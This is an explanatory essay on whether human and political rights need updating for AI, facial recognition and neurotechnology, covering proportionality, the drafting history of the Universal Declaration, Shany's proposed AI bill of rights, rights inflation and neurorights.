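# Updating human rights and political rights for powerful technology and concentrated power

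## Human rights and constitutional rights, and how they change

Human rights are claims that every person has, mainly against states, and international instruments set them out. Constitutional rights are claims written into one state's highest law, which its courts can enforce against ordinary laws and against officials. The two kinds overlap a good deal, and nearly every list of either includes free speech and fair trials. A person whose government ignores a constitutional right can usually go to a local judge, which is often not possible when the right exists only in international law. The best-known texts were written before anyone could match a passing face against a police list in a second, or sell a headset that records brain activity. Lawyers, legislators and philosophers now disagree about how far those texts need revising.

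### What a right consists of

A right has a holder, a duty-bearer who must respect or fulfil it, and a content, which is what the duty-bearer must do or refrain from doing. For example, a prisoner holds the right not to be tortured, the state and its guards bear the duty, and the content is that they must not torture the prisoner. "Everyone has a right to the internet" has a holder and a good but no duty-bearer, so a court has little to enforce until someone specifies who must supply internet access.

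In the 1910s, the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished claims from liberties. A person has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it, and a claim when someone else owes her a duty. For example, a worker may be at liberty to refuse a headset that records her brain activity, but that liberty gives her little protection unless her employer also has a duty not to dismiss her for refusing.

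Some rights protect people from interference with their speech, home or worship. Others are claims to goods such as schooling, health care or social security, which someone has to provide. The distinction is not sharp, since a fair trial needs paid judges and an election needs polling stations. The British philosopher Maurice Cranston argued that claims to goods are not really rights, because a government that lacks the resources cannot have a duty to provide them. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, replied that anyone who cares about a person's liberty should also care about the conditions that let him use it. Cranston's objection applies to a right to be given a house immediately, but much less to a duty to take steps towards housing people. South Africa's constitution gives people a right of access to adequate housing and requires the state to realise it progressively, within its means.

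### The main instruments and the political rights

The US Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the Constitution, took effect in 1791. It consists almost wholly of freedoms from interference and, with few exceptions, binds government and not private parties. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, has thirty articles and covers both freedoms and goods. It is soft law, meaning it guides conduct without binding force. Two 1966 treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, turned most of it into obligations for the states that ratify them. The European Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty in force since 1953, has its own court in Strasbourg.

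Political rights are the ones through which people choose and change their rulers. Articles 19 to 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights cover freedom of opinion and expression, freedom of peaceful assembly and association, and the right to take part in government, with genuine periodic elections, equal suffrage and a secret vote. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees voting and access to public office only to citizens, so a foreign resident may be free to speak and march but have no vote. The US Bill of Rights contains no right to vote, and later amendments only forbid the states and the federal government to deny the vote on particular grounds such as race or sex. Unlike most other rights violations, silencing critics or rigging an election also damages the means people would use to make the government stop.

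### When a state may limit a right

Few rights are absolute. The ban on torture is; privacy, speech and assembly are not, and the drafters of rights have long said so. The American Law Institute's *Statement of Essential Human Rights* (1945), a model list by a body of American lawyers and scholars, already had a separate article on limits. Courts in Europe and many other places now decide whether a limit is acceptable by the proportionality test, which has three steps:

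1. **Lawfulness.** The limit has a basis in law, and the law is clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The limit serves a purpose that the instrument allows, such as preventing crime.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The measure actually helps, no milder measure would do about as well, and the gain justifies the cost to the people it affects.

A measure that fails at any step violates the right. (American courts mostly use a different scheme, in which some rights get stricter scrutiny than others.)

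Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police adopted its current policy on the technology in September 2024. One of the people the system misidentified was Shaun Thompson, a community worker. According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026), it mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist, and officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy in the High Court.

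In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy at the lawfulness step. The claimants had argued that officers had too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. The judges found the policy compatible with the Convention rights to private life, expression and assembly, as Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (2026) reports. An earlier challenge, against South Wales Police, succeeded in 2020 on the ground of excessive discretion. A clear rule can still permit too much, and Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the claimants' narrow focus on whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough left significant questions unanswered.

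The aim is easy to justify, since finding wanted people is a standard reason to limit privacy. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that Mark Rowley, the head of the force, has argued that policing will fail unless it can use technology to keep up with criminals. His argument supports the aim but does not establish that these cameras are necessary in these streets.

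*London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras during a six-month pilot in the borough of Croydon, and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people scanned. The low arrest rate is limited evidence that the cameras were unnecessary, because a scan has little effect on most passers-by and one of the arrests led to a two-year sentence for a registered sex offender. It would be more informative to know how many of the 173 the police would have caught anyway, how serious the offences were, and how many people had Thompson's experience. On what is known, using cameras for a few days to find a short list of violent suspects would pass the necessity test fairly easily, while permanent cameras with a long list of minor offenders would be much harder to justify. Putting the same cameras at the entrance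 to a demonstration would do a different kind of harm, because some people would stay at home to avoid them.

### Four ways to update a right

When a new technology or a new demand strains a right, a society can respond in four ways: reinterpret the right, spell out what it requires in the new setting, add a new right, or keep the existing rights and change the institutions that enforce them.

Canada's Persons Case is a simple example of reinterpretation. The constitution of 1867 let the government appoint qualified "persons" to the Senate, and in 1928 the country's Supreme Court held that the word did not include women. A year later the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, held that it did. In his judgment, Lord Sankey compared the constitution to a living tree. Reinterpretation is attractive because it avoids formal amendment, which is usually slow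 and hard, but later judges can reverse it. The international lawyer Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, warns against relying too heavily on courts and expert bodies to stretch old treaties in this way.

Specification keeps an existing right and spells out what it requires for particular people. Before 2006, persons with disabilities already had, on paper, the same human rights as everyone else. That year the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which set out what states must do to fulfil those rights. For example, states must give people access to in-home and community support, including the personal assistance they need to live in the community and not in isolation. An official can learn much more about what to fund from that provision than from "everyone has the right to liberty."

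The clearest recent example of a new right is the human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, which the UN General Assembly recognised on 28 July 2022 by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The resolution is soft law, but it has had some influence. Shany treats it, along with the International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025, as part of a growing international acceptance of the right. A sceptic could say that poisoned air already violated the rights to life and health, so the resolution only named an existing claim. Many human rights lawyers are also wary of new rights because they worry about rights inflation, where each new right weakens the rest.

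Britain took the institutional route with the Human Rights Act 1998. The country had been a party to the European Convention since the 1950s, but a person whose rights the government had breached generally had to take the case to Strasbourg. Once the Act came into force in 2000, British judges could hear such claims. This made the same rights much easier to use, and Thompson and Carlo relied on them in London. British judges can quash a police policy but cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Convention rights in Britain are still not constitutional rights in the full sense.

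### How the Universal Declaration came about

The Declaration's history begins with the novelist H. G. Wells. In October 1939, weeks after Britain entered the Second World War, he wrote to the London newspapers that the best statement of war aims would be a declaration of rights. *British War Aims* (1939), a cable printed in the Greymouth Evening Star, lists his points, which included food, shelter and medical care for everyone, free choice of employment, protection against mutilation and sterilisation, and a citizen's right to inspect any official record about himself, so that there would be "no secret" dossiers. Data protection laws now grant a similar right to inspect one's records.

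The *Daily Herald*, a Labour-supporting newspaper, and the National Peace Council then set up a committee to work on the text. Lord Sankey, who had given the judgment in the Persons Case, chaired it, and Wells wrote the draft. The committee's 1940 declaration named eleven rights, including a right to knowledge and a right of law-making. Wells argued for it in a cheap paperback, *The Rights of Man*.

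How much this shaped the final text is disputed. Ellis, in *H. G. Wells, World War II and the New World Order*, cites the barrister Geoffrey Robertson, who regards Wells as the principal reviver of the human rights idea in the twentieth century. The drafting records suggest a smaller role. Hobbins (1989), in *Rene Cassin and the Daughter of Time*, found that John Humphrey, the Canadian lawyer who ran the UN Secretariat's human rights division, studied Wells's work alongside texts by several other people and organisations. According to Glendon (2001), in *Diaries of a Forgotten Framer*, Humphrey borrowed freely from two models: a draft then under debate in Latin America and the American Law Institute's statement. Wells probably did more to make the public want a declaration than to shape its contents.

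The UN Commission on Human Rights first met in January 1947. Its chair, Eleanor Roosevelt, invited Humphrey to tea at her New York apartment with the Commission's two other officers, Peng-chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon. Malik wanted to build on the ideas of Thomas Aquinas, and Chang suggested, not quite seriously, that Humphrey first spend six months in China studying Confucianism. They did agree that Humphrey should write a draft, and he produced forty-eight articles, with 408 pages of supporting documents from existing law around the world. That June the French delegate, René Cassin, revised the draft over a weekend, adding a preamble and general principles. The United Nations' *History of the Declaration* still credits Cassin with the first draft, but Hobbins, who published Humphrey's manuscript, and Glendon both show that Cassin was revising Humphrey's.

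Glendon also corrects a more consequential mistake, the belief that the Soviet Union put the economic and social rights in the Declaration. Humphrey included them because many national constitutions already had them, and the US State Department's draft had them too. The Soviet bloc gave the weakness of those articles as one reason for not supporting the Declaration. A General Assembly committee went through the text and 168 amendments in 81 meetings, by the count of the UN Library Geneva. The Assembly adopted the Declaration on 10 December 1948 with 48 votes in favour and none against. The six Soviet-bloc members, South Africa and Saudi Arabia abstained.

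Binding law took another eighteen years. In 1947 the UN Commission on Human Rights was already drafting both a declaration of general principles and a convention setting out whatever obligations states might accept. The Cold War stalled the convention, and in 1952 the General Assembly decided to split it into two covenants. The civil and political Covenant requires states to respect the listed rights at once. The economic and social Covenant requires them to take steps, to the maximum of their available resources, towards realising the rights progressively, which answers Cranston's objection. The Assembly adopted both in 1966, and they came into force in 1976. The United States has still ratified only the civil and political Covenant, and China only the economic and social one.

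### Two new pressures

These texts were written when people could take some things for granted that later drafters cannot, including the basic makeup of human beings. In 1948, torturers could break a mind and propagandists could sway one, but nobody could read one with an instrument, and nobody expected some people to buy a better memory or edit their children's genes. Technology that can inspect or alter minds and bodies raises the question of what exactly rights to privacy and equal treatment protect.

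The drafters also assumed that a government needed many clerks, police, soldiers and taxpayers to exercise power, and that these people could refuse to cooperate. They assumed, too, that governments were a greater threat than companies. Technology that concentrates control weakens both assumptions. Shany notes that AI lets governments run far more intrusive and extensive surveillance than human staff could. No police force in 1948 had enough officers to check 470,000 faces against a list. Shany also notes that human rights law, which states designed mainly to regulate states, is hard to apply to technology companies.

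## The case for new rights and the case against them

In his white paper of November 2025, Shany argues for an international bill of human rights for artificial intelligence (AI). It would be a short list of rights for everyone whom AI systems affect, at about the level of detail of the 1966 covenants. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI threatens interests that are basic enough for human rights law to protect.
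2. Existing rights protect those interests only in part, or too vaguely to guide anyone.
3. Drafting new norms openly, through representative bodies, is more legitimate than having judges and experts stretch old treaties.
4. So the world needs new norms, which would largely build on the existing ones.

Most of his critics accept that AI threatens basic interests. They mainly dispute how large the gaps are and whether new rights are the best way to close them.

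### How the argument works

Some threats, such as police surveillance, are old but now larger in scale. Shany thinks a state might need a stronger reason to give such a task to software than to officers. Other threats have no close parallel. Even an AI system's developers often cannot explain why it produced a particular output (the "black box" problem), so a person who loses a job or a benefit because of that output may get no explanation to contest. AI can also replace a teacher, doctor or judge, and Shany holds that it cannot feel empathy for the person in front of it. The threats without a close parallel are better evidence for a new right. Scale alone is weak evidence because the proportionality test already weighs a measure's benefit against its harm, and the harm grows with the number of people the measure reaches.

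The argument for new rights depends mostly on the claim that existing rights leave gaps. The rights to privacy and non-discrimination clearly apply to AI, but the treaties leave many practical questions open, such as whether clicking "I agree" counts as consent when the user cannot know what a system will infer about her, and whether a lender must test its software for different results across groups.

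Shany also examines newer laws and declarations that might answer such questions, and finds that each lacks something human rights treaties have. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only where there is some connection to the EU, and people can waive its protection against automated decisions by giving explicit consent. The EU's AI Act does not cover national security. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 is not binding. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires states to ensure "adequate" transparency but lets them decide what that means. Its drafters considered adding a detailed list of rights, but people involved in the negotiations told Shany that this was not politically feasible. This supports his claim that there is a gap, but it is also a reason to doubt that states will agree to fill it.

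On legitimacy, Shany argues that judges and expert bodies sometimes extend old rights too far, which provokes a political backlash and produces "mega-rights", such as privacy, with no clear limits. Courts have also decided few cases about AI, partly because companies, not states, develop most of it. Representative bodies could balance competing interests in public, and he thinks this would give companies more reason to respect the result.

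Shany's point about legitimacy fits poorly with his practical advice to start with soft law that a professional association, a group of campaigners or a university could adopt. A university's declaration has no more democratic legitimacy than a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges are elected by a parliamentary assembly. Shany answers that the first text would only start the discussion, and that representative bodies would settle anything binding. That is reasonable, but it means the point supports the binding stage of his plan much more than the soft-law stage.

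In *Is it time to reconsider our human rights*, Shany also thinks the matter is urgent, because protections that society fails to put in place now may be too expensive or impossible to add later.

### The seven rights

Shany proposes seven rights, and they differ in how much they add to existing law.

| Proposed right | Existing rights it builds on | Refinement or new |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | Benefits of scientific progress; health; education | Refinement |
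| Privacy-related protection from harmful uses of AI | Privacy | Refinement |
| Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness | Non-discrimination | Refinement, with some extension |
| Algorithmic transparency and explainability | Fair hearing; information; bans on arbitrary treatment | Partly new |
| Freedom from algorithmic manipulation | Freedom of thought and opinion; privacy | New as a general right |
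| A human decision and human-to-human interaction | Due process and the ban on degrading treatment, in a few settings | New |
| Accountability for harms caused by AI | Effective remedy | Refinement |

Shany lists access, fairness and accountability among the interests with strong claims to new protection, but elsewhere he derives each of them from an existing right. The interest in having a human make the decision is the only one for which he says a new right is necessary.

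Even the refinements can change who has a claim. Discrimination law developed around groups with a history of mistreatment, such as racial minorities. A lender's software might give lower scores to people who fill in forms late at night. They have no such history and may not know that they form a group. Shany would extend protection to cases like this, but not to every unequal result, because a distinction can be lawful when its criteria are objective and reasonable and the harm is proportionate. All seven rights can be limited under the proportionality test.

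### A worked example: the right to an explanation

Algorithmic transparency is the clearest example of a gap among the seven, because several existing rights bear on it but none covers it fully. Suppose a computer score marks a woman as a bad risk, and she wants to know why.

If a judge relies on the score to keep her in detention, she has a strong claim. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans arbitrary detention and guarantees a fair and public hearing, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, expects courts to give reasons for their judgments. Her lawyer can argue that a judge who does not know what the score is based on has not given reasons.

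If a welfare office relies on the score to stop her benefit, she has to assemble a case from parts:

- The right to a fair hearing helps if she can bring the decision before a court, but it may not oblige the office to explain itself beforehand.
- The right to seek and receive information helps her to request documents that the office holds. The office can refuse some requests, for instance if the details would help people to cheat the system, as long as the refusal is proportionate.
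- The ban on arbitrary interference with privacy helps if the office gathered personal data to produce the score. It is less useful if her complaint is only that the decision makes no sense to her.

None of these clearly requires the office to tell her that software was involved, and if she never finds out, she is unlikely to ask for anything.

If a phone company relies on the score to refuse her a contract, existing rights mostly don't cover her. There is no hearing, and Shany considers it highly debatable whether the right to information and the bans on arbitrary treatment apply to private uses of AI in general. The woman can still argue that the state has a duty to protect her from companies, but the treaties do not specify what the state must make a company disclose.

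An Austrian customer was in almost exactly this position when a mobile phone company refused them a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. If the firm claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a regulator or court, which would weigh the firm's interests against the customer's. The customer won because of the GDPR, and someone in a country without such a law would have much less to rely on.

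Shany's draft right would make it much clearer what the duty requires. Everyone would be entitled to know that an algorithm is in use, what it is for, what types of data it relies on and what kind of output it gives. When the stakes are high, they would also be entitled to more, including an explanation that a layperson can understand and that reflects how the system actually reached its result. Those two requirements can conflict. "Your income was too low" is easy to understand, but it may not be the real reason for the result. Shany accepts that good explanations may be unattainable for some systems, and that society would then have to choose between going without those systems and using them without good explanations.

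His draft does less about the phone company. He wants a soft-law text first, so he largely sets aside whether human rights should legally bind private parties. A declaration could still guide legislators and give customers a standard to cite, but customers could not enforce that standard until a state passed a law like the GDPR.

### Rights inflation

The worry that adding rights weakens the others is about as old as the Universal Declaration. Cranston wrote in 1967 that the Declaration's welfare rights pushed all talk of human rights "into the twilight world of utopian aspiration". He wanted to count as human rights only claims that were universal, practicable and of paramount importance.

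In *Conjuring Up New Human Rights* (1984), the international lawyer Philip Alston feared that the UN General Assembly was losing its authority to settle what counts as a human right. By then people had proposed rights to tourism, sleep, disarmament and coexistence with nature. Alston did not expect a political body such as the UN to apply a philosopher's criteria consistently, so he proposed to control the quality of new rights through procedure.

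The General Assembly took up the idea of quality control in 1986. Its Resolution 41/120 has five criteria for a new right, which should:

- be consistent with existing human rights;
- be of fundamental character;
- be precise enough to create identifiable duties;
- come with realistic and effective means of implementation;
- attract broad international support.

Mujib Jimoh, in *Status of “New Rights” Before the African Human Rights Commission and Court*, counts more than fifty proposed rights. Over twelve years the General Assembly recognised only two, one of them the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. That is a small number, although it excludes any rights courts have added by interpretation.

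Jens Theilen (2021), in *The inflation of human rights*, objects that the inflation charge contains no criterion for telling which rights are excessive, so anyone who makes it has to take one from elsewhere, as Cranston did. There is also no firm line between inventing a right and interpreting one. People living under a flight path can claim a new "right to sleep well" or argue that night flights breach their existing right to private life, and the substance is much the same. Theilen thinks the charge still has a political effect, because it makes activists' claims look dangerous, leaves established institutions to decide which rights are excessive, and favours rights that do not disturb the market.

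The charge of "inflation" cannot by itself show that any particular right is a bad idea. Theilen's critique does not apply in the same way to Resolution 41/120, because the resolution supplies criteria that a proposal can fail for stated reasons. Theilen also leaves room for other objections to adding rights. One is that a new instrument takes up drafting time, staff and lawyers that could have gone into enforcing an old one.

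In *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas takes the stricter view that the essential point of international human rights law is to give effect to an underlying morality of human rights. On this view, a new right with no basis in that morality would be a mistake even if it were the only right on the list. This view is useful for testing Shany's right of access to AI, since a person can have a moral right to health care without having a right to any particular software.

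Inflation is a fairly weak objection to Shany's list as a whole, because more than half of it spells out rights that people already have. Shany can also reply that if nobody drafts new norms, judges will have to fit every new problem into the right to privacy, and that right will inflate.

### Whether the old framework is enough

The New Zealand Human Rights Commission concluded in *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) that the country does not need "an entirely new framework" for governing AI. It thinks international human rights law, domestic legislation and Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, already provide a comprehensive foundation. Officials can apply them by identifying which rights a system affects, assessing the impact, and checking that each decision is lawful, proportionate and accountable.

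However, the Commission thinks current law is inadequate. It wants urgent legislation against sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, clearer rules on how legal duties apply to automated systems, and action on the surveillance risks of devices such as smart glasses. It also recommends a national register of the algorithms that public bodies use, and a way to report harm from AI. The register would help the woman in the welfare example more directly than a new right would, because she could find out that a score existed.

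The Commission and Shany agree that there are gaps but disagree about where to fill them. New Zealand has courts, a legislature and an independent commission that can turn a general right into specific rules. Many people live in countries where no institution will do that, and an international text would be more useful to them. But a government that neglects its existing obligations may neglect a new declaration too.

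The campaign group Access Now, in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, blames exemptions more than missing rights. It notes that the AI Act spares police and migration authorities from transparency requirements, and that recent UN resolutions on AI leave out military uses. States wrote those exemptions on purpose and would probably try to write them into an AI bill of rights as well. Shany's best reply is that a human right makes them harder to defend, because each one has to pass the proportionality test. For example, he considers the GDPR's exceptions on automated decisions too generous for a full human right.

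### The risk of admitting a gap

Many human rights lawyers also fear that asking for a new right concedes that the old ones do not apply. Suppose a campaigner argues in court that the right to privacy already forbids secret scoring of welfare claimants. The government's lawyer can answer that the campaigner's own organisation would not be asking the UN for a new right against scoring if the right to privacy already forbade it. The harm would come in the years before the new right exists, when people can rely only on the old ones.

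Careful wording can reduce the danger. Shany specifies that his list would complement existing rights without displacing any. The 2022 resolution on the right to a healthy environment similarly noted that this right is related to other rights and existing international law. The 2006 disability convention is also reassuring, since it presented its detailed duties as what human rights already required.

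The risk also varies across the seven rights. It is serious for privacy and non-discrimination because people are using those rights against AI now, so drafters should present any new text on them as a clarification. The risk is much smaller for the right to a human decision, since existing law does so little to provide it.

### What the experts in Shany's consultations disagreed about

Shany reports broad support in his consultations for working out human rights standards for AI, but participants disagreed on whether a new bill of rights was imperative. Some preferred to build gradually on existing law through court decisions, academic work, detailed case studies and separate approaches for each sector. The size of each camp is unclear because he gives no numbers and the rules of the meetings kept remarks anonymous.

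Shany traces the disagreement partly to two questions. One is whether judges and other legal experts should develop human rights law at all, since voters did not choose them to do so. The other is how likely new standards are in the current political climate, which he describes as apparently dysfunctional, preoccupied with national security and hostile to regulation. Someone could accept his whole account of the gaps and still oppose drafting new standards now, for fear that states would produce something weaker than the courts would.

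There was a broad consensus that a global treaty is unlikely, and that states would heavily dilute any treaty they concluded. Soft law may be easier. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI and human rights, as Shany noted in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. This is some evidence that states can agree on a text about AI, but it is much less clear that they would agree on a list of seven rights with duties attached.

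### Britain: a declaration, a bill, or neither

The think tank Demos made the case at the national level in *A declaration on digital rights*, published in February 2026. The paper drew on interviews with more than 40 experts and built on an earlier study, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing Digital Rights in 2025*. Demos wants a UK Declaration on Digital Rights that would commit the government to basing its technology policy on human rights. It also wants binding regulation across all sectors, bans on the most dangerous uses of technology, routes to redress, and public participation in decisions about it.

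Demos lists seven human rights that data-driven technology is already undermining, and Shany makes seven proposals. Demos wants the declaration and the binding law together, while Shany would start with the declaration and wait for better conditions before moving to binding law. Demos's approach is better for the person whom the phone company refused, but it is realistic only where a government is willing to legislate.

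The British government did not take up the idea. It replied on 9 March 2026 that people can already uphold their rights in UK courts, and that the courts have always interpreted those rights flexibly enough to keep up with new technology (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology*, 2026). This policy of reinterpreting existing rights works only for people who know they have something to complain about and can afford to sue.

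Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed with the government. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, it found existing protections "seriously lacking", partly because people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. It also found that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator rather than a new list of rights. The government's response was due by 14 November, and on 1 December Open Rights Group complained in its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that none had appeared.

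Demos's declaration would be easy for a later government to ignore. International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, argues that constitutional protection for digital rights is stronger and lasts longer than ordinary legislation alone. Britain has no single entrenched constitution that could contain these rights. In countries that do, the durability is also a drawback, because a clause that describes today's technology too closely will be hard to amend.

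### When a new right is warranted

In an earlier article on the right to a human decision, Shany (2023) examined how people have justified new human rights in the past. He found three kinds of justification: moral claims, analysis of the problem, and broad political support. Together with Resolution 41/120 and the objections above, these suggest five questions to ask about any proposal:

1. Is the interest basic, so that people anywhere would suffer serious harm without it?
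2. Take a realistic person with the complaint and argue her case under existing rights, read generously. Does she still lose?
3. Would a statute, a regulator or an official interpretation of an old right fail to solve the problem?
4. Can the drafters name the holder, the duty-bearer and the content precisely enough for an official to recognise a breach?
5. Is there enough support for the right to have an effect, and does the wording protect the claims people can already make?

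A new right is warranted when the answer to all five questions is yes. If any answer is no, there is usually something else worth doing. A right to sleep well fails question 2 because people under a flight path can rely on their rights to private life and health. A right against sexual deepfakes fails question 3 in New Zealand, where the Commission is asking for a statute that it can reasonably expect to work.

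Whether transparency requires a new right depends on the legal system. Inside the EU, the Austrian case suggests that ordinary legislation can secure transparency. Under international law, the woman whom the phone company refused would still lose, and there is no world legislature to pass a statute for her. A national commission can therefore reject a new framework and an international lawyer can propose one without either being wrong.

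The right against manipulation passes the first two questions fairly easily but is weakest on question 4. Shany himself accepts that some steering is harmless or good, such as an advertisement for a cheap product or an anti-smoking campaign, and he expects the line between acceptable and unacceptable steering to emerge slowly from cases. Until it does, a ban on specific techniques, such as subliminal messages, would be safer than a general right. The case for the proposed neurorights, which would protect the brain and mind from technology that reads or alters them, depends mainly on question 2, since freedom of thought is already one of the few absolute rights.

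## Privacy and freedom of the mind

In 2017 the idea of neurorights was based on two academic articles. By 2026 it had led to an amendment to Chile's constitution, privacy statutes in several American states and a standard from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Lawyers still disagree about whether neurorights add anything to freedom of thought and privacy, which human rights treaties already protect. They disagree in part about what neurotechnology can do.

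### Recording and stimulating the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the combined electrical activity of large numbers of neurons. The skull blurs the signal, but the equipment is cheap enough to sell as a headband. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. It locates activity much more precisely than EEG but lags by several seconds and needs a room-sized scanner. Implanted electrodes can record from small groups of neurons or single cells, but they require surgery.

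To decode these signals, researchers record a person's brain activity while the person hears or tries to say known words. They train a program to match patterns of activity to words, then use it to predict the words in new recordings. Implants give by far the best results. In 2023 Edward Chang's team at the University of California, San Francisco, decoded a paralysed woman's attempts to speak at 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later a team at the University of California, Davis, got 97.5% of words right for a man with motor neurone disease, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

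Both patients were physically trying to speak. In 2025 a Stanford team decoded sentences that participants only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The implant could also pick up numbers that participants counted silently. The team showed that a system could ignore inner speech until the user thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

Decoding without surgery is much weaker. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used fMRI to recover the gist of stories people were listening to, after training the decoder on each person for about 16 hours. Participants could defeat it by silently telling themselves a different story. A follow-up in 2025 cut the training to about an hour. In 2025, researchers at Meta reconstructed sentences volunteers were typing. They got about a third of the characters wrong with magnetoencephalography, which needs a magnetically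 shielded room, and about two-thirds wrong with EEG, the method consumer headsets use.

On this evidence, a consumer headset can't transcribe its owner's thoughts, but it may still support cruder guesses. In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste list attention, emotion, arousal and sexual orientation among the things such devices can infer. Even an unreliable guess can hurt someone if an employer or insurer acts on it.

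Other devices change brain activity. Surgeons implant deep brain stimulators to treat Parkinson's disease, and some headbands stimulate the brain through the scalp to help with sleep or concentration. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University and the best-known campaigner for neurorights, became worried after experiments on mice. His team found the neurons in the visual cortex that responded to an image, then activated them with lasers, and the mice behaved as if they had seen the image. The technique needs genetically modified neurons, so nobody could use it on an unsuspecting person.

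### Freedom of thought in the treaties

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It lets states limit only the outward expression of a religion or belief, such as a noisy procession. States may not restrict what a person thinks, and they may not suspend this protection even in a national emergency. Article 19 adds a right to hold opinions without interference. Privacy has weaker protection. Article 17 bans only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference, so a state can justify some intrusions under the proportionality test.

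If a brain scan interferes only with privacy, a government can argue that it needed the scan to solve a murder, but no reason can justify a scan that interferes with freedom of thought.

Courts have said little about what freedom of thought requires, since until recently nobody had direct access to other people's thoughts. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that states must not make people reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts, or impermissibly alter them. The qualifier "impermissibly" matters because teachers and advertisers routinely alter people's thoughts, and an absolute right that covered them would be absurd. It would be nearly as odd for the right to cover every guess about someone's mood, because people guess each other's moods from their faces.

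An absolute right to freedom of thought has to be narrow. Police would violate it by forcing a suspect into a scanner to search for a memory. A company that estimates its customers' tiredness is probably interfering with their privacy instead.

American law does not absolutely forbid even forced alteration of the mind. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed the government to medicate a defendant against his will to make him fit for trial, but only if an important government interest was at stake, the drugs were likely to work without undermining the trial, no less intrusive method would work, and the treatment was medically appropriate. These conditions resemble the proportionality test.

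### Two lists from 2017

The bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights in 2017:

- **Cognitive liberty** is a person's freedom to control their own mind, including whether to use technology that changes it. Ienca and Andorno concentrated on the freedom to refuse.
- **Mental privacy** protects people from others collecting or using information about their brains without consent.
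- **Mental integrity** protects people from unauthorised manipulation of their neural activity that harms them.
- **Psychological continuity** protects personal identity from alteration without consent, even if no harm follows.

Suppose a technician changes the settings on a Parkinson's patient's brain stimulator without asking, and the patient becomes bolder and more sociable. The change does not make him ill or distressed, and he may even like it, so a right against harmful manipulation may not protect him. A right to psychological continuity would, because he did not agree to have his personality changed.

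In November of the same year, Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues published a comment in *Nature* that named four ethical priorities: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. They wanted treaties to include "neurorights". The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, later campaigned for five neurorights, described in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025).

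| What the right protects | Ienca and Andorno | Yuste's list |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the brain | Mental privacy | Mental privacy |
| Choice about using neurotechnology | Cognitive liberty | No separate right |
| Freedom from harmful manipulation | Mental integrity | No separate right |
| Decisions free from tampering | Partly cognitive liberty and mental integrity | Free will |
| Personal identity | Psychological continuity | Mental identity |
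| Equal access to enhancement | None | Fair access to mental augmentation |
| Equal treatment by algorithms | None | Protection from bias |

Ienca and Andorno's rights all protect a person from interference. Yuste's list also covers who gets the technology and whether it works equally well for everyone. Fair access to augmentation is a claim to a good, so it raises questions about cost and priority. Protection from bias largely refines the existing right to non-discrimination.

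The right to free will is the hardest of the proposed rights to turn into law. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has free will, and a judge would struggle to decide whether a device had removed it. It is much easier to prove that a company changed a setting without consent. The proposal therefore fails the fourth of the five questions about new rights, whether an official could recognise a breach.

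Cognitive liberty is older than either list. The American campaigners Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire used the term to mean that people should be free to refuse drugs or technology that alter the mind, and free to use them if they harm no one else. The claimed right to use them has had little success in court. Casey Hardison, charged in Britain with making LSD and other drugs, argued that freedom of thought under the European Convention covered control over his own consciousness. The court disagreed and sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

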